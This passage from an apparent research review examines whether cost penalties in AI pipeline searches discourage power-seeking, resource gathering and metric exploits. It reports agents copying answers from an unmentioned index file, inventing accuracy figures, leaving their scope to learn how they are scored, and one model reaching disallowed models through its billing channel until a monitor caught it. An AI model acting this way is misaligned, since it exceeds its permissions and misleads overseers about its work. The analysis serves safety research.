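Even a complete record of changes omits actions that change nothing, such as reads. SABench ignores reads, so it counts no side effects when an agent looks through a colleague's private messages while looking for the right email. Tu and Tu do penalize reading secrets and making forbidden reads. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) adds that a read can be irreversible, because it can prevent a change that the agent still needs to make. It also notes that evaluations of side effects treat reads at most as wasted calls.

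SABench and ToolPrivBench also don't measure how severe a violation is. SABench records whether an unauthorised message left the workspace, but an unauthorised "thank you" to a customer counts the same as a leaked contract. A penalty on the number of violations would also treat them alike unless someone weighted each kind of violation. ToolPrivBench's tools return prepared text instead of acting on a real system, so the benchmark shows which tool an agent prefers but not what would have gone wrong.

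Some effects also appear only after the test has ended, or depend on people who are not in it. A simulated customer does not act on a wrong email, and a job scheduled for midnight does not run in a five-minute trial. In their experiment, Choudhury and colleagues could measure the harm to absent teams only because they had written tests on those teams' behalf. Without those tests, a favour that broke a team's service would have counted as safe.

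## Do penalties select against pipelines that gather resources or widen their scope?

Penalties on privilege and side effects apply to authority and changes that somebody has listed in advance. A broader worry is that a search for high scores will by itself favour pipelines that gather resources, such as accounts, money, stored data or access to other systems, or reach further than the task requires. A literature search found no study that tested whether pipeline penalties prevent this. Such a study would run the same pipeline search with and without a penalty and compare what the winning pipelines acquired. The available evidence comes from theorems about idealised agents, a pipeline search without penalties, and agents that play text games.

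### Why high scores might favour power

The best-known theorems on this subject define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here the reward function R assigns a reward to every state. V_R(s) is the largest total reward an agent can collect from s onwards if a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the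 average of the larger of two random rewards.

The proofs work by counting reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man in which the player either dies at once or survives and eats a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death has the highest reward in two of them, and one of the survival endings does in the other four. More generally, if going right leads to a copy of every option that going left offers, and perhaps to more, then under certain conditions going right is optimal for at least as many assignments as going left. Shutdown leaves an agent with a single outcome, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to do better by avoiding it.

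These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that its structure has the right symmetries, and that the agent behaves optimally. "Most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling rewards among states, which is not how designers choose rewards. The theorems are about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

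Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimal behaviour and require only that the decision procedure be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. If every setting that leads to the small set has n variants of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. A pipeline optimizer plausibly fits this description, with the main metric as its setting, though applying the theorem to pipelines is an inference. Search spaces tend to contain more broad configurations than narrow ones. For example, six optional tools allow 64 combinations, only seven of which include fewer than two tools.

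An invented calculation shows how a penalty changes the odds. Suppose a search compares one narrow configuration with n broad ones, and all the scores are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A broad configuration wins with probability n/(n + 1). If every broad configuration loses λ, the probability becomes

n/(n + 1) − λ + λⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)

With two broad configurations, a penalty of about 0.17 lowers the probability that the search picks a broad one from two-thirds to one-half. With nine, reaching one-half requires a penalty of 0.4, and a penalty of 0.1 only lowers the probability from 90% to 80%. The more broad options a search has, the more likely one of them is to score very well by chance. Real configurations resemble one another far more than these do, so smaller penalties should be enough. Breadth can also lower the score without any penalty. Sengupta and Wang's coding agent, for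 example, solved fewer tasks with extra add-ons.

### How far the theory applies to pipelines

Critics of the power-seeking argument mostly address its most alarming conclusion, that many agents will pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates this conclusion from the weaker claims that power would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue it. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that agents will permanently disempower humanity.

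The worry about pipelines requires much weaker assumptions, because a pipeline that copies a customer list it doesn't need is a problem even if it doesn't threaten anyone's control of the world. Thorstad's point about competing values also applies differently to pipelines. A person has scruples that count against robbing the bank, but when a search ranks candidates by task score alone, nothing counts against copying the list. A penalty would add one consideration against it.

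*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that this idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A pipeline confined to one database and a calculator has little to gain, so the idea is little help in predicting what a search will do with it. The case for concern is stronger for a pipeline that can open accounts, buy services and run code on the internet.

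Tests may also fail to reveal a pipeline's tendency to gather resources or widen its scope. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown when a new situation gives it the choice. Their result concerns trained agents, but the same difficulty arises in pipeline search. If no test task offers a chance to gather resources or widen scope, a pipeline that would take the chance gets the same score and penalty as one that would not.

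### Drexler's case that cost pressure keeps systems narrow

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that strong optimization can make AI systems safer. The report describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each built for a task, instead of a single agent with wide-ranging goals. Optimizing a system for one task limits what else it can do. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system will not plan a vehicle's route. Abilities that the task does not need take resources to build and run, so a search that penalizes resource use will remove them. Drexler concludes that optimized components will have no spare time to think about world domination.

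The argument requires the task to be bounded in space, time and scope, so that distant or long-term effects add nothing to the score. It also requires the objective to penalize both resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. Under these conditions, a more powerful search should produce a narrower system, because it will be better at finding and removing the excess. Planning also uses resources, so forming a harmful plan that needs a lot of unrelated modelling would incur a large penalty. Drexler adds that designers can set the penalty for computing above its market price to shape the system.

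Drexler and Turner disagree less than they seem to. In Turner's counting argument, extra options have no drawback, while Drexler assumes that they do. Which view better describes a pipeline search therefore depends on the task and the penalties. A pipeline that answers customers' letters has a bounded task, but one scored on sales revenue has an open-ended task, because every new account or mailing list it gathers might raise its main metric.

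Current pipelines also meet the second condition only partly, because their objectives almost never penalize unintended effects. Drexler's examples are systems built for one purpose, whereas most pipelines now use general language models. A model's ability to write malware or persuade strangers doesn't increase the number of tokens it uses for a translation, so a token penalty doesn't select against that ability. The penalty can remove only the parts of a pipeline that use additional tokens, such as extra calls, agents and tools. Even for these parts, the penalty may be too weak, since SHIFT's pipelines gained roles during training although its reward penalized the use of agents.

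Drexler also acknowledges that some combinations of narrow, stable components could behave in unexpected and troublesome ways. He proposes that developers notice and avoid them. An automatic search weakens this safeguard because it tries combinations that no developer has examined.

### A search with no penalty

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) show how an ordinary-looking combination of steps can go wrong. They ran AFlow, which optimizes only accuracy, for 20 rounds on the HumanEval programming problems. The search started from a pipeline that generated one answer with a single model call. The best pipeline it found generated three answers independently and then had the model choose among them.

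Shao and colleagues then gave both pipelines requests for harmful programs from a benchmark called RedCode-Gen. The search had never used these requests.

| Pipeline | Requests refused | Harmful completions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After 20 rounds | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After 20 rounds, with a safety instruction in the choosing step | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The underlying model was the same throughout. Shao and colleagues traced the change to the selection step, which tends to pick the more detailed answer. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. This preference for detail is probably useful on HumanEval, but on harmful requests it selects against refusals.

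Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. If each of three attempts had an independent 36.3% chance of refusal, and the pipeline refused only when all three did, it would refuse 4.8% of requests, close to the 5.6% observed. The match is only rough because attempts at the same request are not independent.

A compute penalty might have prevented this, but Shao and colleagues did not test one. Three attempts take about three times as many output tokens as one, and choosing among them takes more. Suppose the original pipeline used 500 tokens per problem and the new one used 2,000. At Mukherjee and Tanjim's rate of one percentage point per 1,000 tokens, the search would have chosen the new pipeline only if it raised accuracy by more than 1.5 points. Otherwise, it would have kept a single attempt and avoided the harm that came from choosing among several.

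But the penalty would have worked only by making the pipeline smaller. By the same arithmetic, a smaller design with two attempts would refuse about 13% of harmful requests, still far below the original rate. A prompt change that discouraged refusals might add no tokens. HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so neither the accuracy score nor a token penalty would reflect the drop in refusals. The original pipeline also completed more than half of the harmful requests, and penalising added compute would not change that.

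### Spending a resource and acquiring one

The three-way pipeline used more compute but acquired nothing, because once it had answered, the tokens were used up and it had no more access or control than before. Acquiring means ending up with something that can be used again, such as a password, a copy of a database, a funded account or a job scheduled to run later. A pipeline can acquire a great deal in a single call that uses little compute.

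A penalty on token use can even favour pipelines that gather resources, if those resources persist from one test task to the next. Suppose that copying a customer database takes 20,000 tokens and then saves 500 tokens on every task. The savings match the tokens used for copying after 40 tasks. Over 100 tasks, the copy lowers average use by 300 tokens per task, so a search with a token penalty would select the pipeline that keeps it, other things being equal. If the test environment erases everything after each task, copying always uses more tokens than it saves, and the search would select a pipeline that doesn't copy the database.

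Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a theoretical account of how storage replaces computing. Their model of an agent counts several quantities separately, including model calls, tokens in and out, memory operations, and the capacity of the context and of permanent storage. For one standard problem in the theory of memory use, the number of model calls needed grows in proportion to

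n²/(C + S) + n

where n is the size of the input, C is how much the context can hold and S is how much the storage can hold. With n = 1,000 and C = 10, this comes to 101,000 without storage and 2,000 with storage for 990 items. A penalty on calls alone would thus strongly favour the design that stores more. Storing intermediate results is usually harmless, and few real tasks depend on memory this heavily. But the penalty does not distinguish between a pipeline that stores its own calculations and one that stores other people's private data.

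Stored material can also change how an agent behaves. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases and their outcomes, then posed new requests in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The agents often repeated actions that had earned good ratings, such as offering refunds nobody had asked for. On average, 71.8% of their responses worked against the user or the business, compared with none when they had no records. Telling the agents to treat the records only as references lowered the share to 51.4%. If such records save an agent steps, a token penalty will favour keeping them.

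The same study included agents that could adopt tools from public software projects, which widens a pipeline's scope to code that outsiders wrote. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the altered versions, although an explicit instruction to assess safety raised that to 69%. Fetching a tool usually takes fewer tokens than writing one, and skipping the safety check saves more tokens. A penalty on tokens could therefore lead a search to favour pipelines that adopt outside code without checking it, though nobody has measured this.

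A designer could discourage acquisition directly by listing what a pipeline holds before and after each run, including accounts, credentials, stored data and scheduled jobs, and penalizing any increase that the task did not require. This is similar to Tu and Tu's penalty for excess authority, but it would apply to what the pipeline still holds when the run ends.

### How costs leave the count

A penalty applies only to what the optimizer measures. Suppose one pipeline summarises contracts using 10,000 tokens per document, while a rival sends each contract to a free outside service and uses only 500 tokens of its own. If the penalty is one point per 1,000 tokens, the rival loses 9.5 fewer points, so it can be nine points less accurate and still win. The rival has a wider scope because it sends confidential contracts outside the company, yet the penalty favours it.

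Caches, which store earlier answers for reuse, can make a candidate appear to use fewer tokens than it will in actual use, where new tasks will not be in the cache. Many searches run each candidate several times on the same tasks. If the first run uses 10,000 tokens on a task and fills a cache, and the next four runs read from it, the average falls to 2,000. When several candidates share a cache, later ones also appear to use fewer tokens than earlier ones, whatever their design.

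An account opened in one run can also provide free service in the next. Such shifts lower the penalty even if nobody intends them, as do helpers that some impact measures don't count.

At least one real case exists, although it involves a budget rather than a penalty. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which AI agents build and train other AI systems, billed the agents' own model use separately from their experiment budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found that it could reach other models through its own billing channel. It checked its remaining budget before and after each request and saw that the balance did not change. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, before a monitoring agent raised the alarm and the researchers stopped the run.

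The sum is trivial, but the agent both shifted costs out of the count and gained access to models that the experiment's rules did not allow it to use. Lowering the budget or raising the price of each request would not have prevented this. The researchers learned of it from a separate system that monitored the agent's activity, rather than from the spending record. This was one run out of an unstated number, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

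Agents may also widen their scope to find out what the count includes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents under evaluation had left their assigned scope mainly to learn how their work was scored.

The remedy for cost-shifting is mostly careful accounting. Designers can price outside services at what the same work would cost inside the pipeline, and clear caches between candidates. A list of permitted outside services also helps, because designers can only price the services they know about.

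### Penalising power itself

Some researchers have penalized agents directly for power. Most of this work uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each scene offers several actions, which the benchmark labels for money, physical energy, social influence and effect on others' well-being. An agent's power score is the sum of all four over a whole game, averaged over several games. This score measures what an agent gains, unlike a token count.

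Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared two ways of restraining agents on ten of these games. One is a penalty that Pan and colleagues had applied during training. An agent normally prefers the action a with the highest estimated future reward Q(s, a) in scene s. The penalty changes this estimate to

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ

whenever a separate model predicts that the action is harmful beyond a set threshold. The other method leaves the trained agent alone and steers its choices during play. It mixes two sets of probabilities:

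π(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_safe(a)

P_game favours actions that earn points, P_safe favours actions that a classifier rates low on an unwanted quality, and α sets the balance between the two. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and power relative to an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 164 |
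| Trained with the penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 |
| Steered during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 88 |

The random agent gained far less power than the one trained only for points. This fits the worry that high scores and power go together, though some of the gap may reflect longer games, since the power score is a running total. With the penalty, about 90% of the gap disappeared and the agent scored only two fewer points. Much of the power was therefore unnecessary for scoring well, as Drexler would expect.

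Steering with α = 0.5 lowered power by another 10 units compared with the penalised agent, but also lowered the score by 12 points. By the exchange-rate rule, the penalised agent beats the unrestrained one if a unit of power counts for more than about 0.04 points, while the steered agent beats the penalised one only if a unit counts for more than 1.2. At α = 1 the agent ignores the game's rewards and scores no better than chance. Steering needs no retraining, however, so designers can adjust α after training.

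Neither comparison isolates the effect of penalizing power. The training penalty also covered immoral actions and harm to other characters. Each steered agent avoided only one quality, and the power figure in the table is an average over several such agents. An agent steered against every kind of power at once might do better.

Restraining one behaviour can also encourage another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that power-seeking, killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the way the games are written, which often makes lying available as a milder alternative to violence. Similarly, a penalty on a visible form of access could encourage pipelines to use a less visible form that isn't penalised.

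*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that this could happen more generally. Gaining power often helps with a task, so penalising it wherever people observe it may reward agents that gain it discreetly or in places nobody monitors. This is an argument, not an experimental result. MACHIAVELLI cannot settle it because the games label the consequences of every action, which leaves an agent no unmonitored place to gain power, while a pipeline with an internet connection has many such places.

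## Do penalties favour cheap exploits of the main metric?

A cost penalty can also shift a search from one exploit to another, as in the invented example with five configurations. Some real exploits need many more tokens or tool calls than honest work, and others need far fewer. By the exchange-rate rule, raising λ works against an exploit that uses more resources than honest work and favours one that uses fewer.

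### Calling every tool

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, give the clearest example of a costly exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling tools that look up compounds and compute their properties. Each question needs two to six calls, with an average of 3.15. One version of the reward measured only recall, which extra calls did not lower, and another used F1, as in *ASTRA*. Both versions counted a required call only if the model gave the right arguments. In the table, recall and precision refer to tool names.

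| Reward | Calls per question | Recall | Precision | Attempts that never gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 18.33 | 98.3% | 19.7% | 97% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 90.0% | 94.3% | 0% |

When the model was rewarded only for recall, it called nearly every tool, and half of its calls went to a tool it had already used. It almost never reached an answer, so it could have answered at most 3% of the questions correctly, compared with 54% for the untrained model and 60% for the model trained with F1. Two other rewards with a precision term also kept the number of calls close to 3.15, and with them every attempt ended in an answer.

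Each attempt had a length limit throughout. This stopped the model from calling tools forever, but the model still earned the most reward by making as many calls as possible within the limit.

F1 is not a subtracted penalty, but the exchange-rate rule shows how large a subtracted penalty would have to be to reject the exploit. The exploit gained 8.3 points of recall for 15.3 extra calls, so in a choice between these two finished models, any penalty above 0.54 points per call would select the one without the exploit. That is a small penalty, but at Mukherjee and Tanjim's rate of one point per 1,000 tokens, the exploit would still score higher if each extra call used fewer than about 540 tokens, including the reasoning around it and the result.

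Dariani and colleagues also tried to fix the metric by rewarding the model for reporting the tools' results in its final answer. The check required an exact match. Only 57% of the numerical results passed, although the model had reported 92% of them to within 1%, so the reward treated many good answers as failures. Among the versions with a precision term, training was least stable with this one.

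### Padding the answer

Padding is a milder exploit. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person shows in a video. The grader merges synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful", then compares the model's words with a reference list. Extra synonyms therefore do not lower the score, while each new word is another chance to match the reference. The model learned to give long, redundant lists.

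As a remedy, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that stays at 1 until the answer's word count, w, exceeds the reference's, y. They tried three formulas for the factor beyond that point. The middle columns of the table give its value for a reference list of three words.

| Factor when w exceeds y | Answer of 6 words | Answer of 12 words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
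| log y / log w | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| y / w | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (w − y + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 |

All three formulas stopped the long lists, and the score fell by less than one point. The strictest formula also made the reward deteriorate, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. The choice between those two matters little, because their average scores over three runs were almost identical. However, the logarithmic formula, otherwise the gentlest, becomes the harshest when the reference contains only one word, because log y is then zero and a single extra word cancels the whole reward.

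The small fall in the score is hard to interpret because the long lists had inflated that same score. Some or all of the lost points may have come from padding. Determining whether the penalty made the answers better or worse would require a measure that padding cannot raise, such as people's ratings of the answers.

A general token penalty would have done little here. Ten extra emotion words take perhaps 30 tokens, so Mukherjee and Tanjim's rate would subtract 0.03 points, but the unpenalised model leads the best penalised one by 0.34. Lian and colleagues' penalties worked because they compared the answer's length with the correct length, which most pipeline benchmarks don't provide.

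Repetition can pad a model's reasoning in the same way. If a designer gives some credit for long reasoning, to encourage a model to keep working on hard questions, the model could earn that credit by repeating sentences. A token penalty would reduce the credit for useful reasoning as well as padding, so removing the incentive to pad would also remove the incentive to keep working. A penalty on repeated phrases is more selective, although a model could avoid it by paraphrasing.

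### Copying an answer instead of working it out

Exploits that use few resources are the harder problem, because a cost penalty favours them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had both honest solutions and shortcuts. On the standard versions of the jobs, the models used a shortcut in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

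In one job, agents had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls. One agent took two, by finding an index file that the instructions had not mentioned and copying the answers from it. In another job, an agent had to train and evaluate a model in five steps. It made up plausible accuracy figures for the final report, because the submission check covered only the report's form.

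Thaman did not penalise tool calls, but some agents still wrote in their reasoning that they took shortcuts to save effort. One called its shortcut "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". The models whose reasoning Thaman could read explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually as ordinary problem-solving.

A penalty on calls would give copying a further advantage. If copying and honest work score equally well, any positive λ favours copying. Copying can win even when it scores worse, for example because the index is sometimes missing. At one point per call, saving six calls offsets a score six points lower.

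This effect is probably largest on difficult tasks, where exploits are already more common. Thaman made a harder version of each task, which kept the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly. The median number of calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, and the average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and OpenAI's o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. If a shortcut takes two calls in both versions, a penalty of λ per call increases its advantage over the median honest run by 10λ in the standard version and 21λ in the harder one.

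The harder jobs also had tighter limits on time and memory, larger files, misleading extra material and stricter checks. The tighter limits may have pushed agents towards shortcuts, but the experiment changed all these conditions at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of the limits.

Exploits also became more common when Thaman linked the steps of a job into longer chains. The rate rose moderately up to four steps, then jumped at five. In the first four steps, agents can check their own output, for example by counting records. The fifth is the first step where the grader uses data that the agents cannot see, so the jump came when they could no longer check their work. If the inability to check encourages shortcuts, a token penalty that removes checks from a pipeline could have a similar effect earlier in the chain, though the benchmark does not test this.

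On the standard jobs, o3 succeeded in 87.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 86.2%. A pipeline search that kept the model with the highest success rate would choose o3, even though the difference is small enough to be chance and o3 exploited the task far more often. Thaman's measure of success does not detect these exploits, because an answer copied from an index can be correct.

Restricting what agents can access probably reduces exploits much more than a cost penalty would. Thaman hid the extra files, randomised intermediate results and had the grader verify each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of cases, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agent that had copied from the index file completed the task legitimately once it could no longer access the file.

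The index file case also shows that a penalty's effect on an exploit depends on what the penalty counts. Copying from the index used few calls, but it involved reading a file that the task did not require. A penalty on excess authority, like that of Tu and Tu, could count this read and make copying the more heavily penalised route. A token penalty can therefore favour an exploit that a scope penalty discourages. Interference with the scoring itself needs a barrier rather than a penalty, because a perfect score would outweigh most penalties.

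### Guessing and checking

Some shortcuts are harder to classify. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how models reach correct answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions. It looks for solutions that replace the essential step with a guess, a recalled formula or a numerical search, and then check that the result fits.

Such solutions made up 2.2% of the total on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, since only the two harder sets included weak ones. For the strongest version of each model family alone, the share still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and then 26.3%. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the share that relied on such a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for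 GPT-4.1.

A panel of language models made these judgements. On 300 solutions that human experts had also labelled, the panel agreed with the experts on about 75%. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Overall, it flagged slightly too few solutions, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

Ren and colleagues call these shortcuts cheaper than a proper derivation, but they report how often models take them, not how many tokens they save. The saving probably varies. In the breakdowns they give for four models, guessed formulas and guessed answers made up between 66% and 80% of the shortcuts. Recalling a formula is usually quicker than deriving it, but a numerical search that tries hundreds of values could easily take longer than a derivation, in which case a token penalty would discourage the search but favour the guess.

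Some of these shortcuts are arguably not exploits. One question asks for six consecutive prime numbers whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested the numbers near 200,162 and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory that the question was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. The method therefore works for someone who only wants the six primes, and a penalty that favoured it would be having its intended effect.

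In a chemistry question, by contrast, a model had to identify a thallium salt from its share of metal. It recalled one compound and checked that the share matched, but never calculated the share for two rival compounds. The answer was right, but the method would be unreliable on other questions. Stopping after one successful check can therefore be efficient in one pipeline and an exploit in another, depending on whether the check is conclusive.

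Ren and colleagues then told three models to avoid such shortcuts and let them decline to answer. The table shows results for two of the four instructions they tried, on 1,008 solutions to competition and expert questions.

| Instruction | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explains which methods count, and permits legitimate trial and error | 39.8% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
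| Requires a plan first, with each key step marked as derived or guessed | 33.3% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

A pipeline search that scores correct answers would reject both instructions, even though the milder one slightly increases the share of properly derived answers. A token penalty at Mukherjee and Tanjim's rate would save the milder instruction only if it cut more than 1,700 tokens per question. Fuller derivations might well use more tokens, and the penalty would then count against the instruction too. The search would then have to score the method as well as the answer to keep it.

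The form of the answer may also affect how often shortcuts occur. They were more common on benchmarks with answers that are easy to guess and check, such as whole numbers, than on those that ask for a formula. The rate was 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 16% on PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems. Ren and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

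### Security as a second objective

A designer can measure a second quality directly instead of penalising a by-product of poor work. Yu and colleagues did this for coding pipelines in *Harmony Harness*, whose worst-shortfall rule was described earlier. Their method scores code on function (whether it passes its tests) and security (whether it withstands a known attack), with no penalty on cost.

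The search keeps several configurations, each the best so far for a different balance of function and security. In each round, a language model reads the failures of one configuration and edits that configuration's tools, stored advice or control logic. The new version can replace up to two of the current ones if the larger of its weighted shortfalls in function and security is smaller than theirs. At the end, the search picks the configuration whose lower score of the two is highest.

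Yu and colleagues compared this method with other ways of accepting candidates on SecRepoBench, a benchmark where the tasks are to fill in missing code in real software projects. The scores are percentages of the 30 tasks used in the search, averaged over three runs. The last column counts only tasks on which the same code was both functional and secure.

| What the search accepts | Function | Security | Both |
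|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Better function | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Better security | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Better function above a fixed security threshold | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| A higher weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| A smaller worst shortfall | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

The threshold did little for security because further improvements in security did not help a candidate once it had passed. The weighted sum did better, but it allows a large enough gain in function to offset a loss of security. The worst-shortfall rule instead rewards improvement in whichever score is further behind. It beat the weighted sum by 20 points on security (about six tasks), but by only 6.7 points on the combined measure (two tasks).

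The worst-shortfall rule accounts for only part of the full method's result. The method also separates general edits from those specific to one benchmark, and it plans a different sequence of steps for each task. Without these two features, the rule scored only 63.3 on the combined measure. The weighted-sum search had both features, so it is the fair comparison. It scored 70.0 against the full method's 76.7, which suggests a modest advantage for the rule.

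The rule seems to help by changing which candidates survive as starting points for later edits. Its advantage does not come from configurations that no weighted sum can select. Yu and colleagues found that function and security mostly improved together. In a simplified run, one configuration ended up best on both, so any weighted sum with positive weights would also have ranked it first in the finished list.

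Much of the improvement also came from extra work. On BaxBench, where the task is to write complete web applications, the winning pipeline builds the code, tests it and audits its security before making repairs. The share of tasks that were both functional and secure rose from 42.9% to 67.9%, while token use rose from about 31,900 to 63,100 per task. By the exchange-rate rule, a search with a token penalty would choose this pipeline over the starting one only if λ were below 0.8 points per 1,000 tokens. At Mukherjee and Tanjim's rate, the search would reject it, although they chose that rate for much smaller tasks.

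The Darwin Gödel Machine, a rival method, repeatedly produced pipelines that assumed every bug was of one kind common in the search tasks and applied a ready-made repair. Skipping the diagnosis probably uses fewer tokens than investigating each bug, so a token penalty would tend to favour these pipelines. The method gained 20 points of security on the search tasks but none on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of bug.

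### A perfect score for insecure code

One variant of the search raised the combined score for function and security on 30 tasks from the starting pipeline's 46.7% to 100%. When Yu and colleagues inspected the code the winning pipeline had written, they found that it was not secure.

In this variant, unlike the usual method, the model that edited the pipeline could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new version whose function score did not fall. In each round, the model saw exactly what had gone wrong on the 30 tasks and changed the pipeline to remove those errors. The search then tested the new version on the same 30 tasks. A general improvement in security and a patch that only defeats the known attacks would both pass this test, so nothing in the procedure favoured the general improvement.

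Yu and colleagues argue that the fault lay in accepting candidates based on their scores on the tasks being optimised. Both scores came from running real code, so there was no judge to mislead, and the pipeline could not alter the scoring. Their explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the variant does not separate the effect of the raw error messages from that of the lax acceptance rule. Their own method also accepts and selects candidates on the search tasks, so it is still exposed to the problem, though less so. For that reason, they do not treat its search scores alone as evidence.

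The evidence for their method comes from tasks that the search never used. The figures below are for the combined measure.

| Tasks | Starting pipeline | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the search | 46.7% | 76.7% |
| New, with familiar kinds of bug | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| New, with unfamiliar kinds of bug | 36.7% | 66.7% |

The gain was at least as large on the new tasks as on the search tasks, which suggests that the search did not merely fit the pipeline to 30 known attacks. There was still some specialisation, as the gain in security alone fell from 36.6 points on the search tasks to 20.0 on the unfamiliar bugs. Each set has only 30 tasks, so one task is worth 3.3 points.

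If the grader has the same weakness on every task, an exploit of it will also work on new tasks, so testing on them cannot reveal the weakness. A different benchmark is a stronger test. The pipeline tuned on SecRepoBench scored 57.1% on BaxBench without further tuning, compared with 42.9% for the starting pipeline. The pipeline tuned on BaxBench scored 70.0% on SecRepoBench, compared with 46.7% for the starting pipeline.

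A cost penalty could not have replaced these tests. It separates a general improvement from a tailored patch only if their costs differ, and then it favours the cheaper one. A designer can apply a penalty to scores from tasks that the editing model has never seen, but those tasks have to stay out of later rounds, because repeatedly selecting on them would gradually make them part of the search.

### The missing comparison

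None of the experiments described here compares the same pipeline search with and without a cost penalty on a metric with a known exploit. Lian and colleagues came closest. They trained a model with and without a length penalty and found that the penalty removed the padding. But they adjusted the model's weights instead of choosing among configurations, and the exploit they studied made answers longer. Zhang and colleagues removed the cost term from MaAS, but they measured accuracy and spending, not exploits.

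The indirect evidence is therefore uneven. The chemistry and emotion experiments show directly that penalising excess can remove exploits that use too many calls or words. It follows from the arithmetic that a penalty would promote an exploit that scores about as well as honest work and uses fewer resources. Thaman's log task shows that such exploits exist, and the harder jobs show that agents take shortcuts more often when honest work becomes longer. Neither result shows how often a penalised search would select such an exploit.

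Engineers could partly test whether a penalty favours cheap exploits by re-ranking the logged candidates of a finished search under several values of λ and examining each winner with a check that the search had not used. If the penalty does favour them, they should appear more often among the winners as λ rises, until λ is so high that idle configurations win instead. This would measure the penalty's effect on the final choice. Measuring its effect on which candidates the optimizer proposes would require new searches, repeated often enough to distinguish that effect from chance.
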